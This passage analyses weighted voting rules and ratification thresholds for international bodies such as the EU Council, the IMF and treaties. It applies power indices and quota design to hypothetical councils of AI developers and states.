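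Even well-chosen weights can produce the wrong distribution of power. With a simple majority, the largest member often has a bigger share of power than of votes. Under unanimity, every member has the same power. A quota somewhere in between may bring each member's share of power close to its share of votes.

The table applies this to the union of nine states. Penrose's law would make the large state about 2.8 times as powerful as a small one.

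| Votes proportional to | Votes needed | Large state's share of votes | Chance that the large state decides | Chance that a given small state decides | Ratio of the two chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | More than 50% | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% | 255 |
| Square root of population | More than 50% | 26% | 71% | 16% | 4.3 |
| Square root of population | 68.5% | 26% | 36% | 14% | 2.6 |

The quota in the last row comes from a formula that Życzkowski and Słomczyński derived for square-root weights. If $w_i$ is member $i$'s share of the votes, it is equivalent to

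$$q=\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}\right)$$

In 2004 they proposed square-root weights with a matching quota for the Council of the European Union, which the press called the Jagiellonian Compromise after their university in Kraków. About 50 scientists endorsed the plan in an open letter, according to *Invariably Suboptimal* (2008). For 27 member states, the best quota was about 61.5%. The best quota for $M$ members, averaged over many possible population distributions, is roughly $1/2+1/\sqrt{\pi M}$, which would be about 59% for WAICO's 38 founding members.

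The higher quota makes decisions harder to reach. In a very large union, only about 16% of possible coalitions could pass a proposal at the recommended quota, compared with about half under a simple majority. The higher quota is also only partly consistent with the second argument for square-root weights, which supports a quota of 50%. Founders have to choose between giving citizens equal influence and overriding as few of them as possible.

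*Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2026) applied the same idea to the IMF's Board of Governors. The Board has 191 members and usually needs 50% of the votes, but some important decisions need 85%. Petróczy calculated every member's Banzhaf index at each quota from 50% to 87% and compared it with their share of the votes. The sum of the absolute differences was smallest at 59%. Three other measures, including the largest ratio between any member's index and vote share, gave 58%.

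The United States has 16.49% of the votes. Its share of voting power, as measured by the Banzhaf index, was 23.26% at a quota of 50%, 16.93% at 58% and 2.90% at 85%. At 58%, every member's share of power was within about 3% of its share of votes, in relative terms, but only 26% of possible coalitions could pass a decision.

The figure for an 85% quota can mislead, because Japan, China and Germany have the same index as the United States even though only the United States has enough votes to block a decision alone. The index is low because almost every proposal fails when members vote by coin toss, so a veto seldom changes the result. Petróczy also assumes that the IMF's weights reflect what its founders intended. A quota of 58% would reproduce the intended inequality more closely, whether or not that inequality was fair.

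A small council cannot adjust its quota so finely. As the quota of the four-developer council rises above half of the votes, only five distributions of power are possible:

| Quota | Banzhaf index of A (40 votes) | B (30 votes) | C (20 votes) | D (10 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51–60 | 41.7% | 25% | 25% | 8.3% |
| 61–70 | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| 71–80 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 81–90 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |
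| 91–100 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The formula gives a quota of 77, but the indices are closer to the vote shares at quotas of 51 to 60. The formula assumes many members, none of them dominant. The table also shows that a higher quota does not always protect small members. At 85, A, B and C must all agree, and their 90 votes are enough without D, so D's vote never affects the result.

### Letting the stakes set the quota

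Barberà and Jackson instead base the quota on how much each side cares about the outcome. If people who prefer the status quo care $\gamma$ times as much as people who prefer change, the best quota is $\gamma/(\gamma+1)$ of the votes, which is 50% when both sides care equally. The 73.9% required by the Treaty of Nice would be best if $\gamma$ were about 3, which is a strong bias towards the status quo.

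This makes the choice of default very important for an AI council. Suppose that failing to pause development when necessary would do three times as much harm as pausing needlessly. If development continues unless the council votes to stop it, $\gamma$ is 1/3 and a pause should need only 25% of the votes. Either A or B could then impose a pause alone. The council would get the same result if development stopped by default and continuing required more than 75%. A high quota for a pause would protect continued development, the more dangerous outcome. Vetoes like those in the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues have a similar effect, since they protect whatever limits are already in force, strict or lax.

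### Weighting members by the accuracy of their judgement

Some questions have a right answer that every member wants to find, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. On such questions, members who are right more often should get more votes.

Suppose that yes and no are equally likely to be correct, that both mistakes are equally costly, and that member $i$ is right with probability $p_i$. If members make their mistakes independently, each yes vote multiplies the odds in favour of yes by $p_i/(1-p_i)$, and each no vote divides the odds by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the most accurate rule is a weighted majority with weights

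$$w_i=\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

A member who is right half the time gets no weight. If A, B, C and D were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, they would get about 45%, 29%, 18% and 8% of the votes, which is close to their actual shares.

Members could reach these weights without anyone assigning them. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) shows that voters who hold too many votes for their level of accuracy can correct the balance by leaving some unused. This requires voters to know how accurate they are and to share the same goal. Rival developers might not meet either condition, since a company that wants to release a model has a reason to overrate its own safety judgement. It is also doubtful that their judgements would be independent. If all four developers relied on the same flawed test, they would all make the same mistake, and their combined votes would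 wrongly look like strong evidence.

Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, examines what happens when designers are unsure who is accurate. Aambø, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, models four states that jointly own a weapon and vote on whether to retaliate against a suspected attack. Member $i$ votes yes with probability $p_i$ if the attack is real and $q_i$ if it is a false alarm. Adding up the weighted votes gives the coalition a probability $R$ of retaliating against a real attack, which measures its credibility, and a probability $F$ of retaliating by mistake. An adversary that would gain $B$ from an unpunished attack and lose $C$ from retaliation attacks only if

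$$R<\frac{B}{B+C}$$

Aambø compared seven sets of weights in fourteen situations with different values of $p_i$ and $q_i$. The score was the probability that a real attack would receive more weighted votes than a false alarm. Equal weights had the highest average score, 0.932, followed by weights based on technical ability at 0.931. Weights that favoured the states nearest the adversary scored 0.914 to 0.922, and letting one state decide scored 0.719. Unequal weights did better when they matched members' real accuracy and worse when they did not.

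Equal weights lead by a tiny margin that depends on which fourteen situations Aambø chose. The poor result for a single decision-maker is stronger evidence, because a group can outvote one member's mistake. Aambø also assumes that members vote honestly and independently, but acknowledges that real allies would share intelligence.

With equal weights, the best quota was usually two votes out of four. Aambø calls this majority rule, although it is only half. Excluding one situation in which members were almost guessing, the coalition retaliated against 92% of real attacks and 12% of false alarms. With that retaliation rate, an adversary would attack only if its possible gain was at least 11.5 times its possible loss.

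Requiring two votes out of four came out best because Aambø's measure subtracts $F$, the chance of retaliating after a false alarm, from $R$, the chance of retaliating after a real attack, and ignores how rare real attacks are. If one alarm in a hundred were real, about 93% of the coalition's retaliation under this rule would hit a state that had not attacked. Requiring three votes would reduce this risk. In Aambø's most favourable case, where each member recognises 85% of attacks and misreads 5% of false alarms, requiring a third vote lowers $R$ from 99% to 89% and $F$ from 1.4% to 0.05%.

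The same trade-off would arise in enforcing an AI treaty. If two governments with that level of accuracy had to agree before acting on a suspected violation, they would respond to 72% of real violations and 0.25% of false alarms. If either could act alone, the figures would be 98% and almost 10%. Requiring both to agree therefore protects well against mistaken responses, but only when neither government is the suspect.

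### Votes in proportion to computing capacity

Capability is the most obvious basis for allocating votes in an AI body. The body's limits would have little effect if the owners of the largest data centres ignored them, and votes based on computing capacity would give those owners a reason to take part. They may also understand the technology better than other members.

If states had votes in proportion to their AI computing capacity, the United States could pass any proposal alone at any quota up to about 75%, and veto any proposal at higher quotas. It has about 75% of the world's capacity, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025).

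The rule would also reward members for building more computing capacity, which the body may want to restrain. Suppose the four developers' votes equal their units of capacity and a decision needs more than half of the total. If C doubles its capacity from 20 units to 40, any two of A, B and C can pass a proposal, and D's vote can never change the outcome. D would have to triple its capacity, from 10 units to 30, to regain any influence. If all four doubled their capacity, their voting power would stay the same, but the body would have twice as much computing capacity to oversee.

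Oil producers are introducing a similar rule for production limits. From 2027, OPEC+ will set each member's limit at the same percentage of its assessed production capacity, according to the business news outlet Enterprise. Saudi Arabia's energy minister said the system would reward those who invest in production, The Jakarta Post's *New OPEC quotas ignite spending surge* (2025) reported. Countries that have added capacity now have a reason to seek higher baselines, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC+ holds October production targets steady as focus shifts to 2027 quotas*. The assessments can also drive members out. Angola left OPEC after receiving a lower production target than it had asked for, Argus Media reported.

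The comparison supports the objection but does not show how large the effect would be. A higher production limit brings in money directly, while extra votes on an AI council might be worth little to a company that already builds data centres for profit. The incentive to build more would be strongest when a small expansion could change which coalitions win, and for governments that value influence more than profit.

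Founders could weaken the incentive to build by fixing votes according to capacity on a past date. The date would have to fall before negotiations became public, or members would rush to build first. Fixed weights would also become outdated as the industry changed, which is what happened to the World Bank's. Annual reassessments, which OPEC+ plans, would keep them current but restore the reward for building. Founders could instead base votes on the square root of capacity, so that each additional data centre added fewer votes, but this would give members a reason to split.

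## How does a member's power change when only some of those invited join?

Founders choose weights and a quota for the full membership they hope to have, but some invitees may join late or never. The charter therefore needs a rule for the missing members' votes. A fixed quota is a set number of votes, such as 51, whoever joins. A relative quota is a share of the votes held by those who have joined, such as more than half. In the four-developer council, the two quotas give identical results when everyone joins but very different results when someone does not.

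### The council with one developer missing

Suppose D stays out, so A, B and C have 90 votes in total. Under the relative quota, a proposal needs more than 45 votes to pass. Any two of the three members can pass it together, but none can pass it alone, so each has one third of the power, even though A has twice as many votes as C.

Under the fixed quota of 51, B and C together are one vote short without D. A therefore has a veto and needs only one of the other two to pass a proposal. The three can join the yes side in six orders. A is pivotal in four of them and B and C in one each, so their Shapley-Shubik indices are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The Banzhaf indices are slightly more equal, at 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

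If B stays out instead, the other three have 70 votes. Under the relative quota, A's 40 votes are a majority, so A decides everything alone. Under the fixed quota, A and C must agree. D is powerless because A and D together have only 50 votes.

For each possible absence, the table gives Shapley-Shubik indices and the number of combinations of votes that would pass a proposal.

| Missing member | Power under a relative quota (more than half) | Ways to pass | Power under a fixed quota of 51 | Ways to pass |
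|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A 5/12, B 1/4, C 1/4, D 1/12 | 7 of 16 | A 5/12, B 1/4, C 1/4, D 1/12 | 7 of 16 |
| D | A 1/3, B 1/3, C 1/3 | 4 of 8 | A 2/3, B 1/6, C 1/6 | 3 of 8 |
| C | A 2/3, B 1/6, D 1/6 | 3 of 8 | A 1/2, B 1/2, D 0 | 2 of 8 |
| B | A 1, C 0, D 0 | 4 of 8 | A 1/2, C 1/2, D 0 | 2 of 8 |
| A | B 2/3, C 1/6, D 1/6 | 3 of 8 | B 1/3, C 1/3, D 1/3 | 1 of 8 |

A quota set relative to the votes of those who join risks letting one member dominate. When more than half of these votes are needed, a member decides alone if it has more votes than all the other members combined, and this becomes more likely as others stay away. For example, if only two of the four developers joined, the one with more votes would always decide alone.

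A fixed quota risks deadlock because more members gain vetoes as the number of votes held by those who have joined shrinks. If they hold $W$ votes in total and the quota is $q$, a member with $w$ votes has a veto whenever $W-w<q$. Only A has a veto when D is missing, A and C each have one when B is missing, and all three remaining members have one when A is missing. If only two developers joined, they could pass proposals only if they were A and B or A and C.

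Which risk is worse depends on what happens if the council does nothing. If development continues by default, a deadlocked council imposes no limits. A council dominated by A could impose limits, but it might choose ones that mainly hurt A's rivals.

### How far power can swing

Kaczmarek and Rothe (2023), in *Controlling weighted voting games by deleting or adding players*, compared fixed and relative quotas. They measured power by the probability that a member's vote decides the outcome. If $m$ members leave under a fixed quota, a remaining member's probability can rise by at most $1-2^{-m}$, or 1/2 when one member leaves. Under a relative quota it can rise from 0 to 1, so a powerless member can become the sole decision-maker. The largest possible fall is $1-2^{-m}$ under both quotas. These are worst cases and do not show how often large changes happen.

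Kaczmarek and Rothe regard relative quotas as more realistic, partly because a fixed quota can also fail when a body grows. Suppose a fifth developer, E, joins the council with 20 votes and the quota stays at 51. A and E together now have 60 votes, and so do B, C and D together. Each group could pass a measure that contradicts the other's.

The European Economic Community avoided both problems by rewriting its quota whenever it enlarged. The Council needed 12 of 17 votes in 1958, 41 of 58 in 1973 and 45 of 63 in 1981, or about 71% each time. Each treaty stated a fixed number, but the governments treated it as a relative quota. This worked because enlargements were rare and each accession needed a new treaty anyway. If states or companies can join a body at any time, its charter would need to set the quota as a percentage.

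The choice between a fixed and a relative quota matters even if every member has one vote. Suppose WAICO's 38 founding members adopted a quota of 20 votes and only 25 of them ratified. Under a fixed quota, those 25 would need 80% support to pass anything, and each would have about a 0.25% chance of deciding a vote if all voted by coin toss. Under a relative quota of more than half of those who ratified, 13 votes would be enough and the chance would be about 16%.

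Founders can reduce the risk of domination by raising a relative quota. If decisions required two-thirds of the votes held by the developers that had joined, A would need the support of C or D when B was missing. But the higher quota would also make decisions harder to reach when everyone had joined.

A less restrictive protection is to keep the quota at more than half and require at least two members to vote yes. The two-member requirement changes nothing in the full council, because no member can win alone there. If B stays out, A has a veto instead of complete control. If only A and D join, both must agree, whereas a fixed quota of 51 would prevent them from passing anything. The requirement works only if each seat belongs to a different actor, since A could meet it alone by taking two seats.

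The drafters of a small council can test its voting rule against every possible membership, since four developers can form only eleven councils of two or more members. WAICO's 38 founding members could form about 275 billion councils, and there may be no efficient general way to search them. *Control by Deleting Players from Weighted Voting Games Is NP^PP-Complete* (2025) shows that, in the worst case, it is extremely hard to work out whether a limited number of departures could increase a particular member's power. *Control by Adding Players to Change or Maintain the Shapley-Shubik* (2024) shows a similar result for new members.

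A member's power is hard to calculate before anyone has joined, mainly because there are so many possible memberships. The calculation can be manageable for one known membership, and Petróczy has done it for all 191 members of the IMF. Drafters of a large body's rules can therefore test the memberships they think most likely, such as one without the United States or one without China.

### When a new member makes an old one stronger

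An old member's power can increase when a new member joins, even though the newcomer usually reduces the old members' share of the votes. Brams and Affuso (1976) showed this in *Power and size* and called it the paradox of new members. They found real cases in the Council of the European Community and in the US Electoral College, where it happened after new states joined the Union.

The four-developer council has the same paradox under a relative quota. Suppose A, B and C start the council and D joins later. A's share of the votes falls from 44% to 40%, but its chance of deciding a vote rises from 1/2 to 5/8, and its Shapley-Shubik index rises from 1/3 to 5/12. Before D joins, B and C can outvote A with 50 of the 90 votes. Afterwards, they have only half the votes and need D's help to outvote A. A therefore has a reason to invite D, while B and C have a reason to keep it out.

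Luxembourg is the best-known real example. When the United Kingdom, Denmark and Ireland joined the European Community in 1973, it doubled Luxembourg's votes but multiplied the other existing members' votes by 2.5. Montero (2010) compared Luxembourg's position before and after this enlargement, and before and after Greece joined in 1981, in *The Paradox of New Members in the EU Council of Ministers*.

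| Year | Luxembourg's votes | Share of votes | Banzhaf index | Shapley-Shubik index | Expected share of a budget in Montero's bargaining model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 1 of 17 | 5.9% | 0% | 0% | 4.8% |
| 1973 | 2 of 58 | 3.4% | 1.6% | 0.95% | 6.3% |
| 1981 | 2 of 63 | 3.2% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 4.0% |

(Montero prints the 1973 Shapley-Shubik index as 0.001, apparently a misprint, since the exact value is 1/105, or about 0.0095.)

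Luxembourg's share of the votes fell by more than 40% in 1973, but its vote could now change the result. Its yes was decisive when the other yes votes totalled exactly 40. This happened when only the four largest states voted yes, or when only three of those four, Belgium and the Netherlands did. These cases make up 5 of the 256 ways the other eight members could vote. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* shows that the figure of zero for Luxembourg's power in 1958 applies only to votes on Commission proposals.

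Montero points out that Luxembourg's second vote made no difference, because it would have been decisive in the same five cases with only one. The exact quota mattered much more. Luxembourg would have been decisive in 16 cases if the quota had been 40 instead of 41, and in 13 if it had been 42. Negotiators who round a percentage up or down when setting the quota may therefore be deciding how much power a small member has.

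The 1981 enlargement is a cleaner example because every old member kept the same number of votes. Both of Luxembourg's indices rose again. Denmark and Ireland lost power because having 3 votes each no longer gave them any advantage over Luxembourg with 2, so all three countries ended up with the same index.

Montero tested whether the paradox is only a quirk of power indices by using a model in which members bargain over a fixed budget. A randomly chosen member proposes how to divide the money, and the others vote. If the proposal fails, another random member makes a new one. Each proposer tries to buy the cheapest winning coalition by offering its partners just enough to accept. A member's power is the share of the budget it can expect to receive.

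The paradox also appears in this model, but with different winners. Luxembourg gained in 1973 and lost in 1981. The six members with the most votes each gained slightly when Greece joined (Germany went from 15.9% to 16.0%, for example), whereas both power indices show them losing power. Together these six had 50 of the 58 votes, so in this model they could have approved the enlargement out of self-interest even though the budget had not grown.

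The paradox appears under all of these different assumptions, so it is probably not just a product of one method. Montero also cites two laboratory experiments in which the paradox occurred. Predicting which member will benefit is much harder, because that depends on whether members are voting on separate proposals or dividing a prize.

Old members can still lose influence as a group. Ehin (2025), in *The impact of enlargement on the balance of power in the Council*, examined which coalitions could pass or block decisions in a larger European Union and found that further enlargement would shift influence from large and old member states to small and new ones.

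### The US share of votes in Forethought's project

In the AGI project that Forethought proposes, the United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would be reserved for countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% would be sold later to pay for successive training runs, so the project would start with much of its equity unsold. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes, but it is unclear from the proposal whether this means two-thirds of the votes that countries hold at the time or two-thirds of all equity.

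If the two-thirds quota counts only the votes that countries hold, the number needed rises as countries acquire more votes. With only the founders taking part, the United States has 52 of 67 votes, or 77.6%, and can reach two-thirds alone. It can do so until the total rises above 78. If the reserved equity carries no votes, other countries must buy more than 11 of the 23 percentage points for sale before the United States needs any of their votes.

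Companies receive no votes, so their purchases would leave less equity for countries whose votes could reduce the US share. If companies bought the whole 23% and the reserved 10% did carry votes, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, still just above two-thirds.

The reserved equity probably would not carry votes in practice. Forethought would give seats on the project's board only to countries with more than 1% of the investment. Countries in good standing would receive their equity without investing, and nearly all of them would get far less than 1%. If the reserve has no votes and companies buy everything for sale, the US share stays at 77.6%.

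If two-thirds means two-thirds of all equity, the quota is fixed at about 66.7 points. The founders together have 67, only a third of a point more than they need. Until other countries receive votes, any founder with more than a third of a point can block a major decision. If the eight smaller founders had equal shares, each would have almost 1.9 points, enough for a veto.

| Countries with votes | Total points | US share | Points the US needs from others if two-thirds refers to votes held | Points the US needs from others if two-thirds refers to all equity |
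|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | 0 | 14.7 of the other 15 |
| Founders and the reserve, with companies buying the 23% | 77 | 67.5% | 0 | 14.7 of the other 25 |
| Founders and countries that buy the 23%, with no votes for the reserve | 90 | 57.8% | 8 of the other 38 | 14.7 of the other 38 |
| Founders, the reserve and countries that buy the 23% | 100 | 52% | 14.7 of the other 48 | 14.7 of the other 48 |

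Because of the gap in the draft, the same events could lead to opposite results. If companies bought all the equity for sale and the reserve carried no votes, a relative quota would let the United States permanently meet the voting requirement alone, while a fixed quota would give every founder with more than a third of a point a permanent veto. Ordinary decisions are not affected, since 52 points are a majority under either interpretation.

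Under the relative quota, the founders' test in Forethought's main text is the only real check on the United States while few other countries have joined. The test requires six of the nine founders to agree. If everyone voted by coin toss, each smaller founder would have about a 14% chance of deciding a major question, compared with 36% for the United States.

If the smaller founders have equal shares, the founders' test adds nothing at first, because the fixed quota already requires all nine founders to agree. Each would have only a 0.4% chance of deciding the outcome. The test becomes useful later, when the United States could reach two-thirds with the votes of countries that had bought equity.

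The draft treaty omits that test. Without it, a relative quota would let the United States make every major decision alone from the project's first day. The drafters could prevent this by restoring the test, and they should also state which votes the two-thirds refers to.

### Absence and abstention

A member that has joined can still miss a meeting or abstain. If a proposal needs a set share of the entire membership's votes, an absence or abstention has the same effect as a no. If only the votes cast count, the missing votes are left out of the total. This is the same choice as between fixed and relative quotas, except that members' power can now change from one meeting to the next. For example, when B is absent, A can decide alone if only votes cast count, but needs C if the rule requires 51 yes votes.

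Under CARICOM's *Article 29*, most decisions by the Caribbean Community's ministerial councils need yes votes from at least three-quarters of all member states. Absent states count toward that total, so staying away has the same effect as voting no, whether or not the government means to block the proposal.

When only some European Union states take part in a policy, a decision needs the support of 55% of those states, representing 65% of their population, according to the treaty text on EUR-Lex, the Union's legal website. States outside the policy do not count toward these totals, but a participating state that abstains does, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against. A similar rule applied until 2014 under *Qualified Majority Vote (Transitional Provisions)*. The full Council needed 255 votes to make a decision, and when only some states took part, it needed the same proportion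 of their votes.

This distinction makes sense because a decision usually binds a state that abstains but not one outside the policy. An AI body could likewise count the votes of every member that a decision would bind. If C and D agreed to follow a stricter safety test than the others, only they would vote on it. A limit that applied to all four developers would need a majority of all 100 votes, even if some members stayed away.

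Counting only the votes cast makes it easier for a body to act but lets a small group decide for everyone. If only C and D came to a meeting, C could pass a proposal with 20 votes. The usual remedy is a quorum, a minimum number of members or votes that must be present.

A quorum can make staying away more effective than voting no. Suppose the developers require at least 67 of the 100 votes to be present. A and C support a proposal, while B and D oppose it. If all four vote, the proposal passes by 60 votes to 40. If B and D stay away, only 60 votes are present and the meeting cannot decide. Founders can avoid this by requiring a minimum number of yes votes instead, since opponents cannot reduce the yes vote by staying away.

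In bodies that decide by unanimity, a member can sometimes abstain without blocking the decision. In European Union foreign policy, a state that abstains and makes a formal declaration does not have to apply the decision but must not obstruct it. Under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, the decision fails if the states abstaining in this way account for at least a third of the members and at least a third of the Union's population.

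The same arrangement could help an AI body issue a joint statement or fund research that one member did not want to support. It would be dangerous for an agreement to pause development. If B could abstain and continue training its models, the other developers would lose ground to B by pausing and might refuse to pause.

Votes on a member's own conduct need separate treatment. When EU governments vote on suspending a state's rights, the accused state does not vote and is not counted when calculating the majority. If the developers followed this rule in a case against A, B and either C or D could find that A had broken the rules. With a fixed quota of 51, all three would have to agree, so any one of them could protect A by refusing. In a council of two governments, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, excluding the accused would leave its rival to judge the case alone.

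## Who has reason to join, and when should an agreement take effect?

States and companies choose whether to join a body. A member has a say over rules that also bind its rivals, but it must accept decisions it voted against. A state or company that stays out keeps its freedom of action and may still benefit from the members' restraint.

### Extra votes for a reluctant leader

Founders can offer a powerful state or company extra votes to persuade it to join. Suppose A, the largest of the four developers, is reluctant. Each developer weighs three things, measured in points:

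- Common rules are worth one point for every 10 votes the other members held in the original allocation, because binding a larger rival is worth more. If all four join, this comes to 6 points for A, 7 for B, 8 for C and 9 for D.
- Influence is worth 8 points multiplied by the member's chance of deciding a vote.
- Lost freedom costs A 11.5 points, B 8.5, C 9.5 and D 5.

The table gives each developer's net gain if all four join and a decision needs more than half of the votes.

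| A's votes | Chance of deciding a vote (A, B, C, D) | A's gain | B's gain | C's gain | D's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5/8, 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 | −0.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +5 |
| 50 | 6/8, 2/8, 2/8, 2/8 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +6 |
| 60 | 7/8, 1/8, 1/8, 1/8 | +1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +5 |

With 40 votes, A stays out, and the others cannot sustain a council without it. C would get only 6 points from a council with B and D, which is less than its freedom is worth. If C left, B could outvote D every time, so D would leave too.

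Ten extra votes solve the problem. D even gains from them, because A and D can now pass a proposal together. But with 20 extra votes, A has a veto and needs only one partner, so B and C leave. A could then decide everything, but controlling only D would be worth just 9 points to A, so A would leave too.

States sometimes accept very small shares of the vote. Forethought notes that the United Kingdom and the Netherlands joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where they have about 3% and 1% of the votes. However, states give up little freedom by joining a development bank, and they would give up much more by joining a council that could stop a company from releasing a product.

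### The temptation to stay outside

A developer benefits from a council it has not joined if the council reduces a danger that everyone shares. The example assumes no such benefit. The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem for environmental treaties, which no court or police force can enforce. Such a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would do better by leaving and no outsider by joining.

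The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, published a worked version of Barrett's model. There are $N$ identical countries. If country $i$ cuts its pollution by $q_i$ and all countries together cut theirs by $Q$, its net benefit is

$$\omega Q-\frac{c\,q_i^2}{2}$$

$\omega$ is the value to each country of one unit of cuts, whoever makes them, and $c$ determines how quickly the cost of cutting rises. A country acting alone cuts $\omega/c$. In a treaty with $k$ members, each member takes the other members' benefits into account and cuts $k\omega/c$.

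If one member leaves, its own cut falls to $\omega/c$, and each of the remaining $k-1$ members cuts $\omega/c$ less. Total cuts fall by $2(k-1)\omega/c$, so the leaver loses $2(k-1)\omega^2/c$ but saves $(k^2-1)\omega^2/(2c)$ by cutting less itself. The saving is larger than the loss whenever $k$ is more than 3, so the treaty can keep at most three members, however many countries there are.

The table shows the FAO's figures for ten countries, with $\omega=10$ and $c=0.25$.

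| Members | Net benefit of each member | Net benefit of each outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A third country loses nothing by joining, since it gets 4,600 either way. A fourth would get 5,600 if it joined and 6,200 if it didn't, so it stays out. The three-member treaty achieves only about 12% of the possible gain from cooperation.

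The limit of three depends on the shape of the costs and benefits. The FAO reports that with other shapes, anywhere from none to all of the countries may join. When there are many countries, though, large treaties are stable only if cooperation would achieve little. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, studied a simpler model in which each country either cooperates or does not. In this model, even three countries could not sustain full cooperation on some problems, but 200 could on others.

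The model fits AI in one important way, because states have no higher authority to enforce their agreements. Courts will usually enforce contracts between companies, but antitrust law may void a contract to slow down. The model also assumes that outsiders benefit as much as members from each unit of restraint. Outsiders do share roughly equally in a lower risk of global catastrophe, but a body can reserve access to models, chips or profits for its members. Tying safety rules to benefits like these would give outsiders a stronger reason to join.

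Two other assumptions are less realistic. Countries in the model are identical, but a treaty between the few that own most of the world's AI computing capacity could achieve much more than the average three-country treaty. Outsiders in the model also cut by the same amount whatever the members do, but an AI developer outside a pause might speed up to overtake its rivals, which would make membership even less attractive.

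### Outvoted members who can refuse

A sovereign state that joins an organisation can still vote against a decision, lose and then ignore the result. Maggi and Morelli (2003) argued in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* that this explains why so many international organisations require unanimity, even though majority rule would usually serve their members better if someone could enforce it.

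In their model, members vote repeatedly on joint actions that work only if everyone takes part. Each member privately knows whether an action would cost it more than it gains. Suppose a pause brings each of the four developers 10 points but costs each supporter 4 and each opponent 18, so a supporter gains 6 and an opponent loses 8. The group gains 10 points in total if three developers support the pause, but loses 4 if only two do. The best rule therefore gives each developer one vote and requires three of the four votes to pass.

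If each developer is equally likely to support or oppose any proposal, this rule is worth an average of 1 point per vote to each of them. Unanimity is worth only 0.375, because all four rarely agree. But an outvoted developer can save 8 points by refusing to take part. If refusing ends cooperation for good, the developer will comply only if it expects at least eight more votes, since each is worth an average of 1 point to it.

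Maggi and Morelli express this with a discount factor $\delta$, which measures how much a member values the next period compared with the present one. It is lower when governments are unstable or decisions are rare. If $U$ is the average value of a vote, an outvoted member with a net loss of $L$ complies when

$$L\le\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,U$$

In the example, $\delta$ must be at least 8/9. Below that level, the best rule that members will obey is unanimity, because it never requires a member to act against its own interests. A quota between the best majority and unanimity doesn't help, because an outvoted member would still gain just as much by refusing to comply.

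Majority rule is easier to sustain when members tend to want the same things, because cooperation is then worth more to them. Payments from winners to losers can also help, unless members care very little about the future. If the stakes vary, majority rule may work best for technical questions and unanimity for sensitive ones. For example, a member that values future cooperation at 5 points would accept losing 2 points on a technical decision, but not 8 on a pause.

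Some actions are worthwhile even if only some members take part. For such actions, Maggi and Morelli find that when members care too little about the future to obey a majority, the best workable rule lets those who vote yes go ahead without the rest, if enough of them do. Members of an AI body could share research or report incidents this way. A pause is closer to the original model, because one large developer that kept training could undo much of its value.

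The assumptions about the future are harder to defend for AI. Maggi and Morelli assume that members do not know which side they will take on later questions, and that today's vote is no more important than the next. But the leading developer may expect to oppose every pause. It might also believe that a few months' lead would settle the competition permanently, so the threat of losing future cooperation would hardly matter to it. The model also assumes that members notice when someone disobeys, but a state or company might be able to hide a training run.

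Members that have less to lose from a breakdown are harder to punish. Maggi and Morelli suggest, but do not prove, that the best rule might then give vetoes only to the most powerful members. The difficulty of punishing such members complicates the earlier argument that a pause should need few votes if failing to pause would be much worse than pausing needlessly. A quota of 25% relies on A obeying when outvoted. If nobody can make A obey, lowering the quota will lead to more decisions to pause but not necessarily more pauses.

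### Entry into force as a weighted vote

Treaties usually take effect only after enough states have ratified them. This threshold works like the quota in a vote on the treaty, where ratifying counts as a yes and waiting counts as a no. It protects early members from being bound while their main rivals are not.

A threshold can also remove the incentive to stay outside. If the ten-country treaty needed all ten ratifications, each country would be choosing between 20,000 points with the treaty and 3,800 without it. But a country could still gain by withdrawing later. It would get 32,600 if the other nine continued, and they would have little reason to dissolve the treaty, since each would still get 16,600 rather than 3,800.

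The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gas emissions, used a form of double majority. To take effect, it needed ratification by 55 states, including industrialised states responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had about 36% of those emissions and Russia about 17%, so neither could block the protocol alone. After the United States refused to ratify, the remaining states had only 64%, and less than 47% without Russia, which gave Russia a veto. Russia ratified in late 2004, and the protocol took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

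The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 goes further by naming 44 states that must all ratify it before it takes effect, so any one of them can block it. It is still not in force because China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and the United States have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The list prevents the treaty from binding some nuclear powers while leaving others free, but it also allows North Korea to delay a treaty that most of the world has ratified.

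UNCTAD's *International Cocoa Agreement, 2026* (2026) has a more flexible design. It requires ratification by at least five exporting countries with 80% of listed exports, and by importing countries with 60% of listed imports. Côte d'Ivoire has 45.8% of the exports and the European Union 51.9% of the imports, so either can prevent the agreement from reaching its thresholds. Ghana, with 14.9% of exports, can do the same if Ecuador, Nigeria or Cameroon also declines to ratify.

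A member with few votes may be just as important. The countries on the import list that belonged to the previous agreement together account for about 62% of imports. Malaysia contributes 6 of those percentage points, so without it the group would need a new importer, such as the United States, to reach 60%. Yet Malaysia has only 5 votes in the cocoa council, where it votes as an exporter.

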